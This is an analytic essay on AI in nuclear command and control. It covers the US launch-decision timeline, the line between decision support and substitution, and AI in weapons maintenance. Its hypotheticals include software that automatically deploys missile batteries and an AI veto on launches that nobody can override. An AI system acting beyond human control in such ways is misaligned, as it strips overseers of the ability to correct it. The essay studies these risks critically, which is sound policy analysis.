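# Stabilising and destabilising uses of AI in nuclear weapons systems

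## How a nuclear launch decision is made, and what machines already do in it

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each needs a way to notice an attack, decide whether to use its weapons, and send or withhold the order. Specialists call the people, procedures and equipment that do this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of NC3 since the 1950s. The United States is now replacing much of its ageing NC3 equipment, and its military is studying where it might use newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI).

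A common view is that AI should make nuclear war by mistake less likely if it helps people judge a warning, and more likely if it replaces their judgement. Agahi (2026) takes roughly this view in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, arguing that AI's effect on nuclear security depends on how reliable it is and whether safeguards keep it supporting human judgement. Testing this view requires knowing which judgements people make in deciding whether to launch, how many minutes they have, and what machines already do at each point. The United States is the best-documented case.

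### What nuclear command has to do

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions of nuclear command and control in US doctrine. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining weapons and crews. Planning produces the options for using them. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making is the review and consultation before an order, and force direction means carrying out the order or calling a halt. Official lists vary slightly. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review, cited in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), lists attack warning separately and combines force management with force direction.

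The equipment behind these functions developed piecemeal. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, undersea cables and ordinary phone lines. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that even this count understates the system's extent, because many conventional sensors and networks feed into it or could do so. AI in one of those outside systems can therefore affect a nuclear decision even if it was never installed in NC3.

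The arrangement has to meet a double requirement known as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, under any conditions, and must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. Hays uses the military terms positive control and negative control for these two requirements. They conflict because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one.

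The procedures for US intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the long-range missiles kept in underground silos, serve both "always" and "never". Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and to serve "always", two crews can fire them by turning their keys. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused. To serve "never", most US weapons carry electronic locks that open only with codes sent with the order, and no officer can complete the critical steps alone. According to Hays, the locks' designers meant them to slow the process down.

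"Never" covers accidents and unauthorised use, and Knight-Boyle rates the American protection against both as strong. But it does not cover a president who gives a valid order because of a false or misread warning. The system's only protection against that is the judgement of the people in it, which is why AI's effect on their judgement matters so much.

### From a warning to a launch

The most demanding case is a large surprise attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of one, starting with the launch of Russian ICBMs. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. The data go immediately to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center, the war room at the Pentagon.

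By the fourth minute, the warning crews must report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. Blair lists the possible ratings as no, medium or high confidence. A medium or high rating sends the matter to the president. Knight-Boyle notes that other intelligence also counts, and that a call to the president is more likely if the United States is already in a crisis with the suspected attacker. So the first assessment combines a technical judgement about whether this is a missile with a political one about whether the suspected attacker would launch now.

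Advisers then join an emergency conference by phone or video. In most situations, more senior people join as the warning becomes more certain, but in a massive surprise attack the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. STRATCOM's commander describes the threat, the options and their consequences in about a minute. Other advisers may not join in time, and in Blair's account those who do stay silent unless the president asks for their views. The president alone decides. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, although officers must refuse one that is plainly illegal.

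Between the tenth and fifteenth minute, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight. This second detection is important because satellites sense heat and radars sense reflected radio waves, so a fault or an odd natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. But Blair estimates that the president is already deliberating when the radar data arrives, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president under pressure might decide before then.

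The president chooses from strike options in a "black book", carried in a briefcase called the "football" by a military aide who stays nearby. Planners prepare these options long in advance from written presidential guidance. They choose targets, match weapons to them and submit the result to lawyers. The president can reject all the options, wait for the attack to land, or ask STRATCOM for a new one. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that planners could build a new option using a few weapons fairly quickly, but that a crisis would leave no time to design a strike with hundreds.

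To order a launch, the president proves his identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon war room turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it to the launch crews, who check its codes against sealed cards in their safes. ICBM crews can launch about two minutes after they receive the order. Submarine crews need longer, about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch.

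Land-based missiles from Russia take about 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles fired from submarines near US shores take about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing, so there is far less time to decide. The table compares Blair's timeline with a rough calculation that fits the same steps into a 15-minute flight.

| Step | Minutes after launch, Russian land-based missile (Blair) | Minutes after launch, submarine-launched missile (calculated) |
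|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| President hears the warning and the options | 4 to 10 | 4 to 5 |
| President deliberates | 10 to 17 | no time left |
| War room checks identity and sends the order | 17 to 20 | 5 to 8 |
| Missile crews authenticate and unlock | 20 to 22 | 8 to 10 |
| US land-based missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 10 to 15 |
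| First warheads arrive | 27 to 30 | 15 |

The times in the calculated column depend on assumptions. Knight-Boyle believes the war room could send the order in one minute, which would give the president another minute or two. Even then, a president who wants to fire the silo-based missiles before a submarine attack lands has almost no time to deliberate.

Estimates of how long the president would have to deliberate also differ for the slower attack. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes, and analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, says two or three at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that the attack is real. This subtraction seems fair, since false alarms have happened several times. The case for AI in early warning is that it could shorten this assessment and leave the president more time.

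Most paths to nuclear use would probably be slower than this. Former STRATCOM commander Robert Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a president would most likely raise the subject during a crisis or a regional war with another nuclear power. Shanahan notes that leaders might then have days or weeks to decide. The difficulty would lie less in the lack of time than in the quality of the intelligence reports and forecasts they had received by then, any of which software may have shaped.

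### Other nuclear states

Far less is public about other nuclear-armed states. A British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if all communication with home is lost. Hays found no public evidence of an American equivalent. China officially pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) recounts how the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to launch its missiles if nuclear explosions had cut off its leaders. Shanahan believes the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred in some of these states than in the United States.

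Secrecy also limits what is publicly known about the American system. The rules for certifying NC3 equipment and the details of modern weapon locks are not public. Published accounts differ even on what the football contains. Knight-Boyle writes that it holds secure communications equipment, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, it holds war plans and no communications gear.

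### Stability and the reasons for haste

The launch decision in Blair's timeline is rushed because an attacker knows where the silos are, so missiles that stay in them may not survive. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, and in the same timeline American submarines launch their first missiles about 35 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already begun to land.

This difference matters for second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce is the attempt to remove that ability by striking the opponent's nuclear weapons and command system. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, take their idea of stability from the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered the balance stable only when neither side can disarm the other by striking first.

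Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a confrontation, and arms race stability means that no state has an incentive to build up its forces. The same development can damage both. If a state fears that its opponent could find its submarines or mobile launchers, it has a reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons in quieter times.

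Launch on warning is one answer to a counterforce threat. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes it as launching after an enemy has fired but before the enemy's weapons reach their targets. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Writers use the terms differently. Lewis calls launch on warning "launch under attack", a phrase Hays uses only for a launch after the first detonations. The United States retains all of these options and does not disclose which it would choose. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that US forces can withstand an initial attack, so presidents need not rely on launching early.

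Critics of the prompt option argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information, so a false alarm could do much less harm. Defenders, whose case the Congressional Research Service briefing also sets out, reply that the president can already choose to wait, that a president is unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. The two sides disagree mainly about how people behave when they have a warning of attack and only a few minutes to decide, which peacetime evidence can't settle.

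War could also start with an act that nobody meant as a step towards it. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which the act is unintended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state does what it meant to do but crosses a line it did not know was there. Accidental escalation can happen because a machine fails, a person makes a mistake or a commander loses control of some forces. Blair knew of one such mistake, made during an exercise, when STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Inadvertent escalation could happen if an enemy in a conventional war attacked the satellites that carry American battlefield messages. Some of those satellites also carry nuclear orders, so Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. More reliable equipment makes accidents rarer but does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, which can happen even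 when every machine works as designed.

### Three kinds of software

People call several different technologies "AI", and claims about how much AI is used in nuclear command often depend on which one the speaker means.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as taking a set action when a sensor reading meets certain conditions. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can inspect and test the logic. Horowitz and colleagues observe that such systems are dependable in predictable settings, as airline autopilots are, but often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

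In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing rules, and the program adjusts its internal values until it can sort new cases. It can pick out patterns that nobody could write down as rules. But its reasoning is harder to inspect, an adversary can craft inputs that fool it, and it learns the wrong thing if someone tampers with its training data. Good training data for nuclear warning are also hard to produce, as Dumbacher notes, because no one has ever recorded a real large-scale nuclear attack.

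Language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They produce text in response to a request, so one model can summarise intelligence reports, translate an intercepted message or draft a list of military options. That breadth makes them useful to staff officers but hard to test for any single task. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that they were still too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions.

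Rule-based automation is well documented. Hays traces it from SAGE, the 1950s air defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors, through software that filtered cluttered returns at the early missile-warning radars, to 1970s satellites that recognised missile plumes by their infrared signature. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that today's missile warning also uses rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators check the result.

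Most of the public evidence on machine learning concerns software that is planned or in development. Agahi describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. Neither announcement shows that the software is in service. The closest example of a fielded system is Pathfinder, which NORAD uses and which, according to Mishra and Reiner, merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. They do not say how much of it is machine learning or how much it contributes to nuclear warning. They also write that language-processing software is often applied to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports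 within NC3, but they document no case, so the claim is best treated as an inference.

There is no public evidence that language models are used in nuclear command. They are more likely to influence it indirectly. US agencies have been trying out such models for general work, and Shanahan worries that a passage drafted by one could pass from an ordinary assessment into nuclear planning without being labelled as such.

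Mishra and Reiner write that narrow AI tools are already in use in NC3, while Shanahan, in the same month, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into it. Much of this apparent conflict disappears if Mishra and Reiner count rule-based automation as AI and Shanahan means only the newer kinds. Dumbacher, whose account falls between theirs, writes that most of the current US upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning, though planning, intelligence data and early warning are likely exceptions.

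Official statements point towards greater use of AI but give little detail. STRATCOM told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop", and that a gap remained to be bridged before AI entered the nuclear systems architecture. In August 2026 its new commander, Richard Correll, listed AI integration among the Pentagon's current efforts, Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported. He also listed NC3 modernisation, but did not say that AI was being integrated into NC3. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* went further in June 2026, concluding from contracts and government documents that AI of the kind used in the war against Iran was on its way to the nuclear arsenal. Contracts are evidence of interest and spending, but they do not show that a system is in use. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*,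 an interview also from June 2026, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear operations were a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although some work on NC3 cybersecurity was continuing.

Nearly all the systems with a documented purpose are used for situation monitoring. In Blair's timeline, the warning software runs in the first few minutes, before any human has made an assessment. The crews at NORAD and STRATCOM are looking at its output when they state their confidence at minute four.

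## What separates supporting a decision from replacing it

A warning crew that reports high confidence at minute four may have weighed the software's output against everything else it knows, or it may have just repeated that output. An observer might not be able to tell which. The crew has the same authority and the same few minutes in both cases, but if it only repeats the output, the software has made the assessment.

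In decision support, a machine's output informs a human who still forms the judgement and can refuse what the machine suggests. In decision substitution, the output determines the decision, either by design or because no human can check or refuse it in time. The difference is whether a human has the means to notice an error in the output and the power to act on it. If either is missing, the machine is making the decision, even if a human formally approves it.

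A launch decision contains several judgements: whether an attack is under way, how large it is, whether to respond at once, and with which option. Software can replace human judgement on one of these and support it on the rest. For example, a president might be free to refuse to launch but have no way of knowing whether the reported attack is real. So anyone who claims that an AI system "supports the president" needs to say which judgement it supports.

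### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and military writers usually describe human control by the human's place in the process. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a human acts. With a human on the loop, which Horowitz and colleagues call supervised autonomy, the machine acts unless a human stops it. With the human out of the loop, which they call full autonomy, the machine acts and no one is in a position to stop it.

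The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" show what happens if the human does nothing. If a crew falls asleep, a system that needs its approval won't act, while one that it only supervises will carry on. But the labels don't show whether a human who does act has judged anything. American missile crews are in the loop in the strictest sense, since nothing launches until they turn their keys, but they check only whether the order is authentic. Other people judge whether the attack that prompted it is real, so the crews can do their job perfectly and still launch on a false alarm.

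Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, applies the same point to the leader who gives the order. He imagines a chain of software, with no people in it, that takes in satellite and radar data and produces a high-confidence recommendation. The leader makes the final decision, so a human is in the loop, but everything the leader knows about the attack comes from the software. Lin adds that people tend to defer to computers (automation bias). Even a sceptical leader in his example, though, would have no other information to check the recommendation against.

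A human "in the loop" used to do more than give final approval. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang write that in practice people checked and analysed what the warning and communications systems reported, dealt with technical faults, and made the launch decision. Lin's automated chain leaves people only the launch decision. It is unclear how many of the other tasks governments intend to keep in human hands when they promise a human in the loop.

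Klare and Liang propose a firebreak in which states would keep early warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, and a human would have to transfer the output of one to the other. A software fault in the warning system could then not trigger a launch order directly. The firebreak would help less with a convincing false alarm, because a person who only copies the warning across adds no judgement of their own.

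A human on the loop can have more control than a human in the loop. For example, if software moves bombers to safer airfields over six hours unless a commander cancels the move, the commander is only on the loop but has time to phone colleagues, look at other intelligence and change the plan. A president with forty seconds to approve a launch is in the loop but has no time for any of this.

### Four questions to ask of any use

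Four questions do better than the labels at locating the judgement:

1. What does the machine produce?
2. Can a human refuse it?
3. Is there time to refuse?
4. Can a human check the output against something independent?

The questions about time and checking come from a February 2025 workshop in Washington of 30 people from government, research and philanthropy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), presenters were less concerned about outputs that people could validate and use without time pressure than about outputs that nobody could validate and that were meant for a rapid decision. This is expert opinion that nobody has measured. Lin's article, published the same month as the workshop report, includes much the same two tests among six conditions that make a use less risky.

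An AI system's influence on a decision depends partly on whether it produces data, an assessment, a recommendation or an action, and partly on how that output is worded and displayed. Jon Wolfsthal, in a background paper for the workshop, contrasts a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could be based on the same satellite image, but the red box includes an inference about what the enemy intends, and a reader in a hurry may not notice that the software made that inference.

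An officer with formal authority to reject the software's account of a situation will find it hard to do so without another account to work from. Lin's conditions include separability, meaning that people can carry on competently if the AI fails or they switch it off.

A person can check an AI system's output only in the time left after receiving and understanding it. In another of the workshop's background papers, Anthony Aguirre writes that it is unlikely anyone could independently verify such a system's conclusions in the minutes a missile takes to arrive.

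A check is independent of a machine if it would not fail for the same reason. Satellites and ground radars check each other in this way. But if one program merges both feeds before anyone sees them, the crew gets a single answer and cannot compare the two. In Lin's example from November 1979, a training tape ended up in a working American warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would, so someone had to look outside that data to see that the alarm was false. Lin concludes that an AI system assigned to combine the data would almost certainly have reported an attack.

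A recent proposal does well on time but badly on checking. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to model how Chinese leaders would react to American strikes. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons, and the model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several and humans would keep all authority, so the proposal is for what Peters understands as support.

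But nobody could check the figures. Forecasters test a probability by collecting many similar cases and counting how often the event happened. In fifty comparable wars, a 2% event would happen about once and a 10% event about five times, but there have been no comparable wars. Planners could test the model on smaller past crises, but they would have to assume that its skill carried over to a nuclear one. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI models if they predict an adversary's behaviour better than humans can, but nobody can establish that they do in the cases that matter most. Human advisers' forecasts cannot be tested this way either, though advisers seldom give them to the nearest percentage point, and a president can ask an adviser for reasons.

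The table applies the four questions to seven uses in their typical form. A different design could move a use up or down.

| Use | What the machine produces | Can a human refuse? | Time to refuse | Independent check | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance scheduling | Forecast of which parts will fail | Yes | Days or weeks | Yes, by inspecting the part | Support |
| Peacetime route planning for a cruise missile | Draft flight path | Yes | Weeks or months | Mostly, against maps and known defences | Support |
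| Forecasting an adversary's reaction | Odds of each response | Yes | Hours or days in a slow crisis | No | Support, but only if users treat it as conjecture |
| Combining sensor data on a suspected launch | Assessment that an attack is or isn't under way | Yes | A few minutes | Yes, if crews can still see each sensor separately | Support that can easily become substitution |
| Recommending a response during an attack | One or more strike options | Formally | A few minutes at most | Very little | Close to substitution |
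| Lin's automated chain from sensors to leader | Recommendation based on its own assessment | The order, yes; the assessment, hardly | A few minutes at most | No | Substitution on whether an attack is real |
| Automatic launch | The launch itself | No | None | No | Substitution |

Published risk ratings of the same uses differ. The Federation of American Scientists reports broad agreement at the workshop that maintenance carries little risk, and that planning, targeting and decision support carry more. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, puts maintenance and decision support in the same class, as uses whose effect on nuclear risk is uncertain and depends on who uses them, how and why. Views on early warning also differ. The workshop counted it among the low-stakes uses in which rule-based software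 merges several data streams, while Klare and Liang think it is too early to rely on newer algorithms to find patterns in warning data. A label such as "early warning" is too broad for a single rating because it covers both a program that displays two sensor feeds side by side and one that combines them into a verdict.

The grades measure who decides, not how much harm a mistake would do. Word-processing software that completes a typist's sentence in a nuclear headquarters replaces a tiny piece of human judgement, and Lin rightly calls it uncontroversial. His conditions for lower risk therefore also include low stakes and the ability to limit the damage after a failure. The stakes are highest for automatic launch, and he writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision. That is slightly too strong, since the workshop's background papers cite analysts who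 favour delegating it to automated systems.

### The common view as an argument

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, state the common view compactly. Proper use of AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, and improper use could end the world. The case for drawing the line between support and substitution rests on four premises:

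1. Better information makes mistaken launches rarer.
2. Support leaves judgement with humans.
3. Human judgement has stopped errors that machines made.
4. Replacing human judgement removes that check and speeds escalation.

If all four premises are true, the common view follows. Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that military use of AI in the nuclear domain is too new for evidence to settle such claims. Still, some of the premises need more evidence than others.

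The claim that better information makes mistaken launches rarer is empirical, and it is plausible if the information helps show whether an attack is real. It does not extend to all information. Software that helped an admiral find an opponent's missile submarines would fully meet the definition of supporting a human decision, but it would also threaten the opponent's second-strike capability and therefore crisis stability. The common view is most convincing about war by mistake, which is only part of strategic stability.

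The premise that support leaves judgement with humans is true by definition if "support" has the meaning given above. Whether it holds for an actual system is an empirical question. A contractor can call a product "decision support", but the premise holds for that product only if its users can check and refuse its output in a crisis. Much of the argument's apparent strength comes from assuming that products with this label meet the definition.

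Human judgement has stopped a machine's error in at least one clear case. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. It is much harder to say how often people would do the same. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, points out that the famous incidents may be only a fraction of the close calls, because governments keep others secret. The record is also skewed because it contains only alarms that did not lead to war. Horowitz notes that tired, angry and undertrained people cause errors too, so a full comparison would have to count the mistakes that automation prevents.

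Replacing human judgement removes the check that Petrov provided, unless the machine has an equally good check of its own. Whether it also speeds escalation is less certain. McDonnell and colleagues list shorter decision time among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, and longer decision time among the ways it could lower it. Participants in the 2025 workshop saw how the same tool could do both. Faster analysis gives a leader more time to think, but it may also encourage quicker decisions on every side and so speed up the conflict.

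Some people would keep humans in charge whatever the evidence showed. Peters writes that humans should never cede the authority to choose targets or courses of action. Lin thinks decisions about nuclear weapons need wisdom, compassion and mercy, and doubts that computers will have them in the foreseeable future. These are partly moral claims about who should be responsible for a nuclear war, so evidence that a machine detects missiles perfectly would not refute them.

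### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

*The Unavoidable Technology*, a 2021 article by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams in The Washington Quarterly, argued that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. Later writers have described how this might happen. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that AI will mainly help people think about escalation and bargaining, without changing who makes launch decisions.

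Horowitz sets out the optimists' case without fully endorsing it. If software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to deliberate instead of reacting on instinct. Optimists also argue that armed forces want equipment that works, test it strictly and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, and that leaders don't want to limit their own options in a crisis. On this account, many of the frightening scenarios require states to act against their own obvious interests.

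James Johnson, a British scholar of AI and nuclear war, expects the opposite. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), he argues that AI speeds up military operations and leaves less time to think, that operators cannot see why a system recommends what it does, and that the systems lack the context to interpret ambiguous human behaviour. He illustrates this with a fictional "2030 Flash War", in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Chinese software classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends countermeasures. Taiwanese software classifies those as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. Recommendations arrive faster than operators can absorb them, diplomacy falls behind, and a limited nuclear exchange takes place within 48 hours.

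The story illustrates Johnson's position but can't count as evidence for it, since he chose how the software and the officers would behave. Much of the Chinese software in the story only makes recommendations and is officially described as support, but Johnson thinks that enough fast, opaque recommendations will overwhelm the people who are supposed to judge them. He also granted in War on the Rocks (2022) that AI and autonomy might strengthen states' ability to retaliate, and so deterrence, and might even help them manage escalation.

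Both camps can accept that a well-informed leader with time to think is safer than a rushed one. They disagree about whether AI will provide that time or competition will use it up, and about how cautious armed forces will stay when they fear that a rival is moving faster. Zatsepina sides with the pessimists, arguing that the stabilising uses depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. Her objection is strong against using AI to aid diplomacy or arms control, where the other side has to cooperate. It is weaker against using AI to reduce false alarms from a state's own sensors, which the state can do without anyone else's trust.

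Horowitz suggests that people may trust a technology too much when it is new, because they expect more than it can do, and use it too little later, when it may work better than they believe. He also expects states that are confident of their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, since they have less reason to hurry. These predictions are theoretical, but they imply that the same program could safely support decisions in one country and come close to replacing them in another.

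### Hard cases

If an AI adviser shows a president a single strike option with sixty seconds left before missiles land, the president can still refuse it and ride out the attack. A human therefore still decides whether to launch, at least in form, but the software has determined which option to use, because nobody can draw up an alternative in a minute. If the same software is the only source for the claim that missiles are coming, its output also determines whether the country is treated as under attack.

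A human adviser with about a minute to speak, such as STRATCOM's commander, could leave the president in nearly the same position. The president can at least question the commander, who may know things that never reached the sensors. But most of the pressure in this case comes from the plan to fire vulnerable missiles before they are hit. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that a state can gain decision time without AI in several ways, some of them less risky. Lin gives the example of giving up silo-based missiles, which would remove the need to launch them on warning.

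A president could delegate launch authority in advance to an officer, for use if the capital is destroyed. This takes the decision away from the president and brings its own dangers, such as an officer who misreads the situation, but it is not decision substitution, because a human still judges at the moment of use. The Soviet Perimeter system seems to have combined delegation with decision substitution. Accounts of it conflict, but according to Horowitz most suggest that when it detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Under that arrangement, an officer would still decide what to do after a machine had determined who would make the decision.

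A defender of automatic launch could reply, with some justification, that a machine following preset rules also carries out an earlier human decision, since the leader who wrote the rules decided that an attack should bring retaliation. Johnson (2022), in *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines*, accordingly writes of "pre-delegating" force to machines. But somebody or something must later decide that an attack has happened, and the leader cannot know when writing the rules whether that finding will be correct. An officer with delegated authority can look at the evidence and conclude that the rules were not written with this situation in mind, whereas a machine can do so only if its designers foresaw the need.

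The last case is a machine that can only veto a launch. A participant in the 2025 workshop raised a version of this idea, in which an AI agent could take over and prevent a launch. The machine could be software between the president and the missile crews that blocks an order whenever it finds no sign of a real attack, and that nobody can override. Unlike the electronic locks on American weapons, which test only whether an order is authorised, it would test whether the order is justified. This is substitution in favour of restraint, because the machine's decision to block an order would be final.

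Suppose, for illustration, that veto software blocked 90% of mistaken launch orders but also 1% of justified orders to retaliate. Many people would accept that tradeoff. But the 90% figure depends on the software's errors being independent of the president's. If the software used the same satellite data that had misled the president, it would usually make the same mistake and let the order through. Nobody could measure either rate with any confidence, because there is no record of real attacks to test the software on.

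The veto would also change what other states believe. It strengthens "never" at the expense of "always", and an enemy that thought it could trigger the veto by hacking the software or feeding it false data might conclude that it could strike first and escape retaliation. The state that owned the machine might fear this too, and build more weapons or delegate launch authority to officers whom the machine could not block. So even if replacing the human decision prevented mistaken launches, it could leave both sides less secure in a crisis. The designers could add an override to restore confidence in retaliation, but a president who was convinced that missiles were on their way would probably use it, even if the machine was right that there was no attack.

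## AI in the safety, security and upkeep of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons spend nearly all their time in storage, in silos or on patrol, while people have to maintain them, guard them and make sure that a presidential order would reach them. Software that helps with this work rarely has to produce an answer within minutes, and people can often check the answer by opening a panel or walking to a fence. If AI can support human judgement anywhere in the nuclear system without replacing it, it is most likely to do so in upkeep.

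McDonnell and colleagues give the usual argument that these uses are stabilising. Software that detects a badly calibrated fuse, a suspect microchip or an intruder makes accidents and theft less likely, which helps ensure that weapons "never" detonate by accident or without authorisation. Software can also keep communications working after an attack, so that weapons can "always" be used when ordered. This helps crisis stability too, since leaders who expect to stay in contact with their forces have less reason to fire early.

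The table describes each use in its typical form.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failure | Repair records, sensor readings, photographs | Parts likely to fail soon | Maintenance crews | A crew removes a sound part, or a part fails without warning |
| Monitoring stored warheads | Storage conditions, findings from dismantled warheads | Warheads that need inspection | Inspectors | Inspectors open a healthy warhead; a missed fault stays hidden |
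| Modelling ageing weapons | Old test results, experiments on materials | Estimate of whether a weapon would still work | Laboratory scientists | Possibly never, without a test explosion |
| Guarding sites | Camera images, entry records, staff behaviour | An alert | Guards | Guards find nobody; a missed intruder shows only after the harm |
| Routing messages | Condition of each satellite, radio and cable link | The path a message takes | Usually nobody, because the software sends it | The message arrives late or not at all |
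| Finding flaws in command software | Program code, network traffic | Suspected flaws and intrusions | Programmers and network defenders | Programmers find nothing wrong; a missed flaw shows when an attacker uses it |

### What the record shows

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveys public sources on the three countries for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The American examples include drones that scan the surface of B-52 bombers for maintenance crews, and a commercial platform for predicting the readiness of F-35 fighters, some of which can carry nuclear bombs. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident submarine missile. In India, the director of a government missile laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable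 Agni and Prithvi. An Indian company also makes an autonomous anti-drone system for protecting sites such as nuclear installations. Most of the Chinese functions in the survey concern guidance, sensing, simulation and drones, though the academy that designs China's warheads has run a seminar on AI in materials research.

Much of this evidence comes from trade press and manufacturers' web pages. Most of it concerns AI for aircraft and missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, rather than AI inside warheads or silos.

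AI use is better documented at the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American warheads. In January 2025, according to Saalman, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models. NNSA (2025) reported that by August, Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for all three laboratories to study subjects including the ageing of plutonium. The agency was also using AI to analyse diagnostic data and plan experiments.

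Commercial AI models contain little information about warheads because the useful data are secret. A Sandia researcher said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that these models often give inadequate answers to questions from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The three laboratories have therefore built a prototype. Each trains a copy of the model on its own classified data and shares only the model's adjusted internal values, not its documents. Software averages the three sets of values, and the next round of training starts from that average. NNSA has also authorised its first cloud system for this class of secret data, with Amazon. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that the government can no longer lead in AI and has to keep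 up with industry.

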